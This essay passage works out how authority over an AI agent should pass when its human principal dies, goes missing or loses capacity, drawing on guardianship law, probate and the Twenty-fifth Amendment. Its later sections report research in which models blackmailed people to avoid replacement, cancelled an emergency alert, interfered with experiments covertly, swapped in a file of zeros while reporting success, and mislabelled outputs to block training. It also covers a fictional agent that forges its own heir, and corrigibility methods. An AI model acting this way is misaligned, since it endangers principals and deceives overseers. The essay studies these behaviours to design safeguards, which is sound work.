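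The two sides also disagreed about which test of capacity to apply. Redstone's lawyer argued that the trust's definition should govern, according to Courthouse News. Redstone's team wanted a California court, where evidence of incompetence must relate to the specific decision in dispute. A judge kept the case in Massachusetts, which might have helped Dauman, according to Fortune (2016).

Redstone's law firm, Hueston Hennigan, says it prepared for losing the argument over his capacity by having the trustees and directors who would take over if he was incapacitated approve his decisions as he made them. The decisions were supposed to stand whether or not he had capacity. But this did not settle who the rightful trustees were, because the removals themselves had given Shari a majority.

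No trial settled whether Redstone was competent. In August 2016, Dauman and Abrams dropped their claims and resigned from the trust, and Dauman stepped down as chief executive. The judge had wondered aloud several times about Redstone's competency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Viacom settlement approved after deal reached to protect Sumner Redstone's granddaughter* (2016).

An AI agent's transfer rule can borrow the law firm's idea when capacity is in doubt. If the importer and her named successor both approve an order, it should be valid whichever of them turns out to have had authority. Joint approval should not be enough to change the successor, since the person approving the change might gain from it. The rule should also avoid the trust's mistake of letting rivals decide when to start an examination.

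### How often guardians abuse their position

Court supervision does not guarantee that a guardian will behave well. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Florida Takes Aim At Professional Guardians*, campaigners claim that the state's professional guardianship industry is "teeming with abuse". The article describes guardians who sell family homes and keep relatives in the dark about payments. When the person in their care dies, guardians can also seek to manage the estate. If the estate is worth at least $100,000, the guardian and the guardian's lawyer could each receive 3 per cent of it, so both could profit from the death.

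These allegations come from a campaign group, which gives no count of guardianships that went well. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reviewed 20 closed cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. It also found hundreds of other allegations but could not tell how widespread abuse was, and in 2016 it reported that the national extent was still unknown for lack of data. The cases do show that abuse can last for years under a court's supervision.

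A Florida court can appoint an emergency temporary guardian for 90 days, and then for another 90, if someone's health or property seems to be in imminent danger. Lawyers and members of the public told the Florida House of Representatives that courts often did this without telling the person concerned. Since 2015, that person and their lawyer have been entitled to at least 24 hours' notice, unless the petitioner shows that notice would cause the person substantial harm. A temporary guardian with full command of an agent could move all the person's money on the first day, so an emergency order should list the few things the agent may do.

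### A procedure with deadlines

Section 4 of the US Constitution's Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, deals with a president who cannot or will not admit to being incapacitated. It transfers power quickly, and allows an argument afterwards:

1. The Vice President and a majority of the cabinet (or of another body that Congress chooses) declare in writing that the President cannot do the job. The Vice President becomes Acting President immediately.
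2. The President can reply in writing that no inability exists, and then takes the powers back unless the Vice President and the majority object within four days.
3. If they object, Congress has 21 days to decide, or slightly longer if it was not in session. The Vice President stays in charge only if two-thirds of both houses vote that the President is still unable to serve. Otherwise the powers return.

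The Vice President gains from a finding that the President is incapacitated and also has to agree to it, which would normally be a bad design. But the Vice President cannot act without the agreement of others, most of whom the President chose. If the President objects, the Vice President can keep the powers only with a very large majority in Congress, and the President gets them back if Congress does nothing.

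That protection also makes the procedure slow to start, because cabinet members may be reluctant to declare the president they work for unfit. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, White House staff had the papers ready, but the cabinet never signed them.

A family has no cabinet or Congress, so the importer would have to choose substitutes in advance. Her accountant and an independent doctor could approve a temporary transfer, and a professional panel with no connection to either of them could hear any dispute. The short deadlines are worth copying, as is the rule that power returns to her if nobody proves she is incapacitated.

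### Who may report and who decides

Anyone, including the daughter who stands to gain, should be able to report that the importer has died or lost capacity, because the people closest to the importer will usually know first. They should report under their own names. An anonymous tip could prompt the provider to check on the importer, but it should not start a transfer.

The decision should belong to people who gain nothing from either answer. That excludes the successor, the next in line, the provider and any doctor one of them has hired. A principal with a valuable agent could require two clinicians, at least one of whom examines her in person and alone. They should assess whether she can make the decisions this agent needs, such as approving a supplier or a share sale. Forgetting the date, or a birth name as Redstone did, does not show whether she can make those decisions.

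Requiring two clinicians to certify incapacity helps less than it seems to. If each wrongly finds incapacity in 5 per cent of cases (an invented figure), two whose errors are independent would both be wrong in only 0.25 per cent. But if both rely on a daughter's account of how the principal behaves at night, they will tend to make the same mistake. At least one should speak to someone outside the household.

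### Returning authority after recovery

A temporary successor may not want the principal to recover. Florida requires guardians to tell the court if their ward may have regained capacity, and gives priority to hearings on restoring capacity. This duty is sensible, but it relies on guardians to make a report that may end their own role and fees.

A finding of incapacity should therefore expire, perhaps after 60 days, unless an independent examiner renews it. The importer should also be able to ask for her agent back at any time with a simple message. As under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the successor would have a few days to object and the panel a few weeks to decide, and authority would return to her if the panel missed its deadline. For someone with permanent dementia, the examiner could renew the finding for longer so the family does not face a new assessment every two months.

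The daughter could write that message herself, or stand over her mother while her mother writes it. Someone should therefore talk with the mother privately before full authority is returned to her. Returning only part of it would often be enough at first. For example, the importer might resume control of her mail and small payments in April while someone else still approves share sales.

### Missing and captive principals

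The model act on powers of attorney counts a person as incapacitated if she is missing, detained (including in prison), or outside the United States and unable to return. If the principal has not chosen someone to decide whether she meets this test, a lawyer, a judge or an appropriate official can certify that she does. This is practical because an importer in a foreign jail is as unable to pay her staff as one in a coma.

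If the rule were applied carelessly to an agent, it would reward a successor for arranging the principal's detention. When she is absent, an independent fiduciary should therefore receive enough authority to keep the business running, and the named successor should gain nothing until somebody knows why she disappeared. Evidence that he caused her absence should disqualify him, just as if he had drugged her.

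A long absence should not automatically count as death either. Hu and Long admit that any system that eventually treats silence as death will at some point declare a missing but living person dead. Their design lets guardians suspend a death claim when the principal is incapacitated, and a transfer rule could extend this to missing people. Once a claim is suspended, only a court should be able to declare the importer dead. If she returned after that declaration, she should regain command of the agent, but payments made honestly in her absence would have to stand.

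Kidnappers often send videos to prove that a captive is alive. Such a video should stop any death claim, but it should not restore her authority over the agent, because her captors would be dictating her orders. She should regain authority only after she has met an independent person somewhere her captors cannot reach her.

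## What the agent may do before a successor takes over

Confirming a death takes days at best, and an inquiry into a suspicious one can take years. Between the principal's death or incapacity and the time a successor can take control, the agent still has access to her money. The limits on what the agent may do in that period largely determine how much of the money a killer can put beyond recovery.

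Lyle and Erik Menendez shot their parents in August 1989, and police arrested them the following March, according to EBSCO's *Menendez Brothers Are Arrested for Murdering Their Parents*. A jury did not convict them until March 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *From the Archives* (1996). By then there was little of their parents' estate left to forfeit. The Seattle Times' *Court Records Show Menendez Estate Is Now A Pittance* (1994) reported that the family had almost exhausted the estate, which was first valued at $14.5 million. The family had spent about $1.5 million on the brothers' defence, $3.9 million on taxes and more than $4.1 million on two houses, mostly for mortgages and upkeep.

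About a seventh of the $10.8 million spent went to the defence. Taxes and mortgages would have come due no matter who killed the couple, so a rule for the period before a successor takes over has to limit losses from delay as well as from theft.

### Four settings for the same four weeks

Suppose the furniture importer's agent manages $500,000 of investments and spends $40,000 a week for her company, half of it on wages, rent and insurance. On the night she dies, it has just told her broker to sell $50,000 of shares. It has also paid a $20,000 deposit on a shipment of tables, with another $40,000 due if it confirms the order. Nobody can take over for four weeks.

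| Setting | Value lost | Money exposed to misuse | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | $120,000 | None through the agent | A rival company |
| Preservation only | $15,000 | $80,000 | A regular payee who inflates bills |
| Completing tasks already begun | $70,000 | $110,000 | Anyone who planted a task before the death |
| Carrying on as before | Almost none | $660,000 | Whoever has her phone |

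If the agent stops completely, the company forfeits its deposit and loses $100,000 of business as staff leave and customers go elsewhere. The investments are safe from theft, but nobody can sell a failing share. A rival who would pick up half of the lost business and has an 80 per cent chance of success can expect to gain $40,000 by disabling the agent. A false report of the importer's death would work just as well as killing her.

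Under a preservation-only rule, the agent pays wages and regular bills, collects money that customers owe, and asks the factory to hold the tables. If the rival can then win only $5,000 of business, his expected gain falls to $4,000. The exposed $80,000 is four weeks of regular spending, which a thief could reach only through an existing payee.

An agent that only completes tasks already begun buys the tables, finishes the share sale and pays the current week's bills, then stops. The company loses business in later weeks because nobody pays the staff. This setting also lets someone profit from planning a killing. A daughter with her mother's passcode could start a large purchase from a friend's company on Monday and kill her mother on Tuesday, and the agent would still complete the purchase.

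Until a successor takes over, the best default is for the agent to preserve the principal's assets, though some orders it has already given will need to go through. Carrying on as before costs the company almost nothing if everyone is honest, but the agent will keep obeying whoever is logged in and could transfer the whole portfolio out before anyone reports the death.

### Orders already given

In *In Re Capuzzi Estate* (Cavanagh, 2004), the Michigan Supreme Court had to decide whether a transaction that an agent had started could be completed after the principal's death. Eugene Capuzzi, a doctor, told his son Michael, who held his power of attorney, to transfer some partnership shares to Michael and his brother, leaving out their sister, Christina. Michael gave the order on 10 August 1998 and repeated it the next day. Their father died on 14 August, and on 19 August the partnership refused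 to make the transfer because his death had ended Michael's authority.

The court ruled for the brothers. Michael had done everything required of him while his father was alive, and only the partnership still had to act. If he had still had a step left, such as sending another form, he would have had to stop, whatever his father had wanted. Three of the seven judges agreed with the result but objected to any suggestion that a company must obey such an order without checking the human agent's authority.

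By this reasoning, the importer's share sale should go through, since the broker already has a complete order. The agent should not confirm the tables, because that requires a new decision. The distinction is easy to program if the agent records when it sends each order and whether it has anything left to do.

However, *Capuzzi* concerned an order that benefited the person who gave it. Nobody disputed that the father had wanted the transfer, but a killer could use the same rule to protect an order he placed an hour before the murder. American banking law has a useful limit. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4-405*, a bank that knows a customer has died may, for ten days after the death, still pay cheques written on or before that date, unless someone claiming an interest in the account tells it to stop. An agent's provider could let ordinary orders through but hold any unusually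 large order from the few days before the death, or any that pays a possible successor.

### Acting without knowing of the death

Older American law was harsh on people who unknowingly dealt with a human agent after the principal died. In the New York case *Weber v. Bridgman*, the court held that an agent's act after the principal's death was void even though the other party had no notice of the death, because "there can be no agent where there is no principal".

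Modern rules usually protect people who could not have known that the principal had died. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal's death ends a human agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it. Michigan's statute on powers of attorney and Switzerland's *OR Art. 406* (2025) have similar rules.

An AI agent has no savings to lose in a lawsuit, so protection from liability should go to the people and businesses involved. A supplier who delivered chairs on Wednesday should keep the payment, and a provider that had not heard of the principal's death should not have to refund it. The daughter who found her mother's body and then typed an order had actual knowledge of the death, so she should get no protection, however normal the order looked to the agent.

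### What counts as notice

A grieving child in Hu and Fangting's fictional scenario complains, "My father is dead and his agent has not noticed." An agent that reads its principal's mail might learn of the death before the bank does, for example from a letter of condolence, but letters are easy to fake.

The legal tests set different thresholds. Michigan's test requires "actual knowledge" of the death, and a separate statute on service members' powers of attorney, the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 35.501*, provides that an official report that someone is "missing in action" is not knowledge or notice of death. For incapacity, the American Law Institute requires notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has made a finding. A human agent could therefore keep acting for weeks after a principal's stroke. That delay makes sense when the alternative is to end the authority altogether, but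 it is too long for an AI agent that can empty an account in an hour.

Any credible sign of death or incapacity, such as a hospital's message or a relative's signed report, should put the agent into preservation and prompt the provider to check. A transfer should begin only after someone independent confirms the death or incapacity. If the report were false, the importer would lose a few days of new orders, and she could end preservation by proving who she is. A rival could still send a false report every month, so after the first one the provider should require stronger evidence from the same source.

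Banks get a "reasonable opportunity" to act once they know of a death. For an agent's provider, a reasonable opportunity might be minutes, because the provider can change the agent's settings centrally. Notice to the provider should also count as notice to every other agent working under the importer's authority, such as the one negotiating her freight rates.

### A caretaker with limited powers

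Some legal systems require a human agent to keep working after the principal dies if stopping would do damage. Switzerland's *Code of Obligations* (1911) presumes that the arrangement ends at death, but the agent must continue until an heir or representative can take over if ending it would endanger the principal's interests. The German rule, translated in LawEuro's *Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, presumes in case of doubt that the arrangement survives the death. If it does end, the agent must still carry on where delay would be dangerous. Both rules support letting an agent keep protecting the principal's interests rather than stopping all work.

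They also assume that the human agent can recognise danger and use judgment. In American probate law, a special administrator temporarily manages an estate until the permanent representative is ready. The Maine Legislature's *Special administrator; appointed informally; powers and duties* lists the duties of an informally appointed administrator as collecting and managing the assets, preserving them, accounting for them and handing them over. An administrator appointed by a court in formal proceedings can have much wider powers. In Utah, these are the same as a permanent representative's except where the court limits them, according to the Utah Legislature's *Utah Code Ann. § 75-3-617* (2026).

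California's version is the easiest to turn into settings for an agent. California's *Probate Code section 8544* lets a special administrator protect property, collect income, bring or defend lawsuits and sell perishable goods without a court order. Borrowing money or mortgaging land requires one. At the importer's company, the agent could chase unpaid invoices and sell stock that is about to lose its value, but it would need the court's approval to take out a loan or sell the warehouse.

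The caretaker should be the independent fiduciary the importer chose in advance, or one the court appoints if she chose nobody. He would direct the agent within these limits and keep a record of every order. The importer's daughter could tell him which supplier to pay first, but she could not give the agent that order herself.

### Releasing powers in stages

The successor still has to learn the work, and an honest one should not have to wait for the end of every inquiry. Her authority could grow in three stages:

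1. **Records.** Once the provider accepts that the importer has died, the daughter can see the accounts, contracts and pending orders. She cannot change or download them, and private letters stay closed unless her mother chose to share them.
2. **Routine acts.** After a few weeks, she can direct ordinary work, such as answering customers and paying known suppliers their usual amounts. The caretaker can stop any order and must approve anything outside the usual pattern.
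3. **Irreversible powers.** When the inquiries into the death are complete, she can sell the business, add large new payees, release secrets, delete records and edit the agent's memory.

Each act belongs in a stage according to whether anyone can undo it, whatever sum is involved.

Even in the first stage, a killer could read the records to learn what the police might find, so the provider should log what she opens and keep any evidence about the death out of her view.

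In the second stage, a spending limit also caps how much someone could steal. If the daughter can spend $2,000 a week without the caretaker's approval, she can take at most $52,000 in six months. The "carrying on" setting exposed $660,000 in four weeks.

Inquiries should count as complete when officials have determined the cause of death, the police have no open investigation in which the successor is a suspect, and nobody has a pending claim that she caused the death. For most deaths, this will take weeks or months.

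### When nobody solves the killing

Some investigations never end. If a burglar killed the importer and escaped, a rule that waited for a final finding against the killer could keep her innocent daughter from full control forever. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports that American police cleared 47.4 per cent of reported violent crimes in 2025, by arrest or by "exceptional means". That figure combines murder with rape, robbery and assault, so the rate for murder alone could be quite different. A cleared case may also end without a conviction.

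After, say, a year, an independent reviewer should check whether there is serious evidence against the successor herself, even if the police have not solved the crime. If the reviewer finds none, she should receive the remaining powers, but lose them if a court later finds that she committed the crime. If the reviewer does find serious evidence, the caretaker should stay until a court decides the claim against her.

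A daughter who left no evidence would gain control after a year, and a longer wait for everyone would do little to deter her. At the 5 per cent yearly discount rate used earlier, a prize worth 100 today is worth 95 if it comes after a year and about 72 if it comes after six and a half years, roughly the time from the Menendez killings to the convictions. The wait is useful mainly because it gives investigators time while the assets are still there.

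The caretaker's own authority should expire regularly. American states already limit how long an estate's representative may run a dead person's unincorporated business without court approval. The limit is one month in Illinois (Illinois General Assembly, *Operating business of decedent*), four months in Minnesota (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *2025 Minnesota Statutes*, 2025) and six months in California (California Legislature, *Probate Code section 9760*). If the importer's company is a corporation, its directors keep running it. An agent could similarly return to bare preservation unless a court or independent panel renews the caretaker's wider powers.

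Regular review also makes it harder for a caretaker to prolong the job for the fees. If a dispute looks likely to last for years, the court could approve a sale of the business to an unconnected buyer and hold the proceeds until the verdict.

### Orders that take effect on death

The importer may also have left orders for her agent to carry out when she dies. An order to send her grandson a farewell letter is harmless, but people have used similar arrangements as threats. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents about American surveillance, gave encrypted copies of his files to several people and arranged for them to receive the key if something happened to him. He wanted to make sure that "nobody feels incentivized" to kill him, according to Techdirt's *Snowden's 'Dead Man's Switch' May Just Make Him A Bigger Target* (2013).

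In *Snowden's Dead Man's Switch*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2013) objected to having Snowden's documents released if he died, because someone who wanted them public might kill him. Readers replied that the arrangement also gave the American government a reason to protect him from everyone else. Both effects are possible, and which is stronger depends on who wants the secret published and what they would do to get it published.

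Suppose the importer can prove that a supplier bribes customs officers, and she orders her agent to publish the evidence when she dies. The supplier would gain 10 by silencing her but lose 15 from publication, so he has good reason to keep her alive. His competitor, however, would gain 10 from publication. An attempt to kill her with an 80 per cent chance of success is therefore worth 8 to the competitor, twice the cost assumed earlier of 4, and catching him would not undo the publication.

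The threat protects her only if the supplier knows about it and believes it. *dead man switch*, a mailing-list post by the pseudonymous StealthMonger (2013), points out that an adversary can inspect an open-source program but cannot verify secret instructions to a lawyer. An AI agent could therefore make a more credible threat than a lawyer. But if the threat is published so that the supplier can check it, his competitor also learns how to get the evidence released.

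The agent may also publish by mistake. IBTimes UK reported that a cryptic tweet in 2016 started rumours that Snowden had been killed. An agent that relied on such rumours would have released everything while he was alive. If the importer died in a car crash, publication would deter nobody but could still hurt employees named in her files. She could tell the agent to publish only if she is murdered, but it would then have to wait for a finding of murder, and the supplier could avoid publication by making her death look like an accident.

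Orders to retaliate are worse. The importer might tell her agent to wipe the supplier's computers if he has her killed. The attack cannot protect her once she is dead, so a human executor would probably refuse to carry it out. An agent that cannot refuse makes the threat more credible, but nobody can call off the attack if the agent has blamed the wrong person.

We Need API Liability's *Dead Man's Switch Autonomous Agents*, an advocacy page, describes a hypothetical founder, Alice, whose agent acts if she gives no sign of life for seven days. After she dies, the agent locks out her employees, moves the company's money into escrow and publishes confidential documents. The page proposes requiring a living person, such as an executor or company officer, to sign each consequential action. Without a signature, the agent would enter a safe state.

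Requiring someone to sign before the agent publishes secrets is the right rule, although it weakens the deterrent because the supplier could bribe or threaten the signer. The importer could reduce that risk by giving the evidence to a newspaper while she is alive. An agent should never accept an order to retaliate, even if someone signs it.

Gifts and payments on death need protection against forgery. According to the law-firm guide *Mandates in German Civil Law and their use in international Estate Planning*, German law lets people arrange tasks that begin at death without the formalities of a will, even when the human agent has power to make gifts. An informal instruction is enough for an AI agent to send a farewell letter. But the agent could also send $100,000 because of one typed sentence, so a large gift should require a valid will and go through the executor.

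### WAKE, an early attempt

*WAKE* (Omodaka9375, 2026), a protocol published by a pseudonymous developer, combines several of these ideas. It divides the period after an owner stops responding into three phases. In "Vigil", the agent tries to reach the owner and then emergency contacts, and a person the owner chose confirms the death. In "Eulogy", the agent pauses discretionary work, keeps critical tasks running for a grace period, delivers final messages and gives people different levels of access. In "Rest", it archives its memory, reduces it to structured knowledge or deletes everything, depending on what the owner chose.

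Eulogy is close to the preservation setting, and the owner can specify which tasks continue and for how long. But the agent records a sign of life at every interaction, so a daughter using her mother's phone could keep Vigil from starting. The phases also don't include a check on how the owner died. If the owner had chosen to delete everything and the grace period ended during a murder inquiry, the deletion would destroy logs that might identify the killer, so it should wait until the inquiry is over.

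WAKE remains a hobby project. Omodaka9375's *WAKE* repository contains a working server with 23 tools and 69 tests, but no published releases and no evidence that any provider has adopted the protocol.

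## When the agent or its provider stands to gain

The agent itself, or the company that supplies it, may gain from harming the principal, just as a relative, a rival or a robber may. An agent can gain without feeling greed or fear, if a transfer would help it reach goals it acquired in training. Almost any goal gives a capable agent some reason to avoid replacement, because a replaced agent cannot finish its work. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Hudson, 2025, *Corrigibility Transformation*).

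Suppose the furniture importer plans to replace her agent with a cheaper one on Friday. If she has a stroke on Thursday, it may be weeks before anyone has the authority to replace it, and fewer people will check its work until then. Her daughter might then take over and let it spend $10,000 without asking, up from her mother's limit of $1,000. If no successor ever came forward, the agent would control her money with no human supervising it.

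An agent that handles the importer's mail could bring this about using only its ordinary access. It could hold back a reminder about her heart medicine, send her doctor her most confused messages, or spend months praising whichever relative would supervise it least. The risk therefore depends largely on whether real models would do such things.

### A test with an executive's life at stake

In 2025 Anthropic tested leading models from several companies in fictional workplaces where they could harm someone to protect themselves or their goals. In one scenario, a model could avoid replacement by blackmailing a person at the company. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent, according to Fortune (2025).

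In a more extreme scenario, the model screened a company's emergency alerts. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an executive was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. Fortune reports that most of the models took actions that led to the executive's death when they both faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with his plans.

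Nobody was in danger, and Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would deploy current models this way. But telling models not to endanger people only made them misbehave less often, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says*.

In the scenario, cancelling one message was enough to cause a death. An agent that filters its principal's calls and runs her household could have the same power over her. Her medical alarm should therefore reach a human directly, and the agent should have no way to silence it.

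### What researchers found in newer models

Anthropic has since trained its own models out of this behaviour. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test, according to The Next Web (2026). In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier models' behaviour to their safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chat without tool use. When given tools and placed in a dramatic situation, the models seem to have fallen back on what they had learned from text about AI, including science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

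The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations much like the test. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised people who faced ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and improved the model's behaviour in a wider range of situations.

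A score of zero on one test is weak evidence about other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A principal's stroke may well be unlike the situations an agent was trained on.

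*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) searched newer models for other failures. In one simulation, a model working for a research team objected to an experiment that the team had decided to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11 of those 19. The other 11 models concealed their interference in only one of 220 runs, although all of them sometimes interfered openly. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario to particular models, so the figures do not rank the models fairly. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test.

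Another of their experiments is closer to a dispute over incapacity. An AI had refused its instructions on ethical grounds, and other models had to label whether it had followed them. When told that a truthful label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74 per cent of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the figure fell to 3 per cent. The motive appears to have been moral objection rather than self-protection. But an agent that has to judge whether the importer is still competent, or which relative should succeed her, may also know the consequences of each answer. A reviewer can use the agent's logs as evidence but should not rely on its judgement.

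An agent might also serve a new principal badly without saying so. Lynch and colleagues describe a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file the experiment depended on with one full of zeros, which prevented the planned change to the model. It then reported that the run had completed successfully, and admitted the swap only when the project leader questioned it directly. It is unknown whether a change of principal could lead to similar behaviour. The importer's daughter would have little idea how well the agent used to work, so the provider should keep some routine tasks from before the transfer and have the agent repeat them afterwards.

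### Making the agent indifferent

One line of research tries to remove the agent's stake in the change. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a hypothetical AI that people can destroy with explosives if it turns against them. An AI that would rather survive has a reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's goals so that it values being destroyed exactly as much as surviving and so has no reason to interfere with the detonator.

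The method works for any event that the designers do not want the agent to influence. Let:

- u be the value that the agent's original goals give to an outcome;
- U(E₁) be the average value the agent expects if the event happens;
- U(E₀) be the average value it expects if the event does not happen, given the same history up to that point.

Whenever the event happens, the agent uses an adjusted value:

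v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Suppose the event is the daughter taking over from the importer. The agent expects a value of 6 if the importer stays in charge and 10 under her more permissive daughter (both figures are invented). Without the adjustment, the agent would gain 4 by making the change certain. The adjustment subtracts 10 and adds 6 to the value under the daughter, so the average there is also 6 and the agent gains nothing by hurrying the change. It still has a reason to work well for the daughter, because a good year worth 12 now counts as 8 and a bad year worth 8 counts as 4.

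The adjustment also covers a successor who would shut the agent down. If the agent expected 0 from him, the adjustment would raise that to 6, so the agent would have no reason to conceal the importer's death.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) adapts the idea to agents that learn from rewards. When the rewards change, the agent receives a single correction equal to what it could still have earned under the old rewards, minus what it expects to earn under the new ones. In the paper's example, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later earns rewards for serving anyone who has one. Without the correction, the robot gives wristbands to everybody, including teenagers, so that it can serve more drinks. The correction cancels that later benefit, so the robot gives wristbands only to people who look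 old enough.

An agent that expected to work for the daughter might similarly start trying to please her while her mother was still in charge. With the correction, it would serve the mother until the transfer and the daughter afterwards.

### Indifference is not loyalty

An agent with no reason to cause the change may also have no reason to prevent it. If the event in the formula is the importer's death, the adjustment cancels whatever value the agent placed on keeping her alive, so although the agent would not poison her, it would not give up anything else it values, however small, to call an ambulance.

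A designer could instead apply the formula to the handover that follows the death. Both futures in the comparison would then include her death, which would still count as a loss. But a handover is almost certain once somebody has confirmed a death, and the formula requires a value for the future without a handover. Armstrong warns that the calculation can break down when the agent knows that this future is impossible. Armstrong recommends using an event with a fixed probability, such as a quantum measurement, but a person's death has no fixed probability.

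*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves that an agent of this kind would not give up anything it values, however small, to ensure that other agents it creates obey a shutdown order. By the same reasoning, the importer's agent would make no effort to ensure that the separate agent negotiating her freight rates answers to her daughter.

They also found that the method can give an agent a reason to cause the change. Their agent plans as if nobody will ever press its off switch. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But if it builds a device that presses the switch whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10, because heads is then the only outcome without a shutdown. If the coin is replaced by the company's quarterly results and the switch by a transfer of authority, the agent would expect to gain from reporting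 the importer as incapacitated after every bad quarter.

Other flaws appear when the agent's gain is very small or zero. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an agent that is compensated only once it reaches a point where a human could switch it off. The agent will avoid that point if it gains even slightly by doing so. Keeping the agent exactly indifferent at all times does not solve this, because its choice is then often undefined. If the human breaks every tie, the human makes so many decisions that there is little point in having an agent. Armstrong and O'Rourke also acknowledge that their correction is unstable, because an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it.

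Hudson's method replaces exact indifference with a slight preference for accepting change. It scores each action by how well things would go if the agent refused all changes, then adds a small bonus if the agent accepts them. Suppose carrying on with its work scores 10 and stopping to block a change scores 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the best choice is to carry on and accept the change, for a score of 10.1. In Hudson's tests, the method worked in simple simulated worlds, and language models with a version of it in their instructions were much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor.

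But the method does not discourage an agent from blocking a change if doing so has no downside for the agent. It also applies only to changes that come through "designated channels", so somebody still has to decide which messages count. The agent would cooperate with a thief who controlled the channel.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent maximises its total reward over time, no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across a broad class of situations. The proof does not cover Hudson's agent, because that agent considers only the reward for its current action. Developers also cannot simply insert any of these formulas into a current language model, because nobody has written down such a model's goals as an equation.

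*The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes from this research that safeguards must constrain an agent from the outside, without relying on its cooperation. The provider should therefore keep the list of successors where the agent cannot edit it, and should change the credentials itself during a transfer. The agent could report signs that its principal is ill, but its report alone should never start a transfer.

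### An agent that poses as its own heir

An agent might pass every formal check by inventing its owner's successor. Hu and Fangting describe a fictional inheritance standard that requires each agent on a blockchain to have a verified human owner and a human heir. In the last stage of their exercise, an agent buys identity credentials on the black market and hires people through online labour platforms to pass the biometric checks. It then names its own new account as the heir, so when its real owner dies, control of the agent passes to that account. The official reading the file finds everything in order, but has "been unable to arrange a meeting with the owner".

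Hu and Fangting draw on Krook's analysis of how an AI could commit crimes through hired helpers. Each helper knows too little to be guilty, and software cannot legally have criminal intent, so prosecutors may have nobody to charge. The designers in the exercise can respond only by requiring stricter proof that the owner is human, which makes a convincing fake human more valuable.

For the furniture company, the remedy is fairly simple, because the accountant has known the daughter for years. The rules could also require any successor to meet the independent fiduciary in person and show that they understand what they are taking on. This would be much harder for agents whose owners have always been anonymous, as many owners on blockchains are.

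The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may allow a similar result without forgery. A person forms a limited liability company, signs an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. On Bayern's reading, the company can continue to own property and make contracts, although no human is left in the company to overrule the program. Model company law normally dissolves a company that remains without members, but he argues that the agreement can override that rule. Other scholars dispute his reading.

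If the importer named such a company as her successor, she would in effect give control of the agent to the agent itself or to another program. She might do so knowingly, as someone who writes a fixed will for an agent does, but her agent could also suggest the company to her as a convenient legal form. A provider should accept a company as successor only if it names a living person who can give the agent orders and is responsible for those orders. If that person leaves, authority should go to the independent fiduciary until the company names a replacement.

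### Why punishment does not work on software

A human trustee who steals can lose a house and a career and spend several years in prison, but an AI agent faces none of these penalties. In the formula for when someone gains from causing harm, C (the expected punishment plus the effort and expense of trying) may therefore be close to zero for an agent, apart from the risk that someone will shut it down or retrain it. Even a tiny expected gain could then give the agent a reason to cause harm.

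*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, rejects placing a legal duty on the software because nobody could enforce it and an agent has no assets to pay a judgment. It proposes placing the duty on the developers and on the companies that offer agents to users.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think that the law will also have to act on AI agents directly, because their owners cannot watch everything they do. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so a court could deter it by taking these away. But the court would first have to know which agent to punish, because a penalty on the wrong one would deter nobody. They imagine a man who lets an AI improve his home internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents.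 Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility.

Their solution is an "A-corp", a company that AI agents run but identifiable humans own. Each of its official acts would need a digital certificate linking the act to the company and, through it, to the owners. This is almost the reverse of Bayern's company, because an A-corp must have a human owner. An A-corp would also have assets to lose, which would raise C above zero. But those assets could also raise A, because an agent that manages a company's money has more to gain when the owner can no longer restrain it.

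After a principal dies, an agent's certificate can still work even though it no longer connects the agent to a living person. On Wednesday morning, the importer's agent would sign a payment with a certificate that identified a woman who had died. The provider should therefore replace it with one that names the caretaker, and later with one that names the successor, so that every payment can be traced to someone who could have stopped it. Any agents that the importer's agent had created would need new certificates too.

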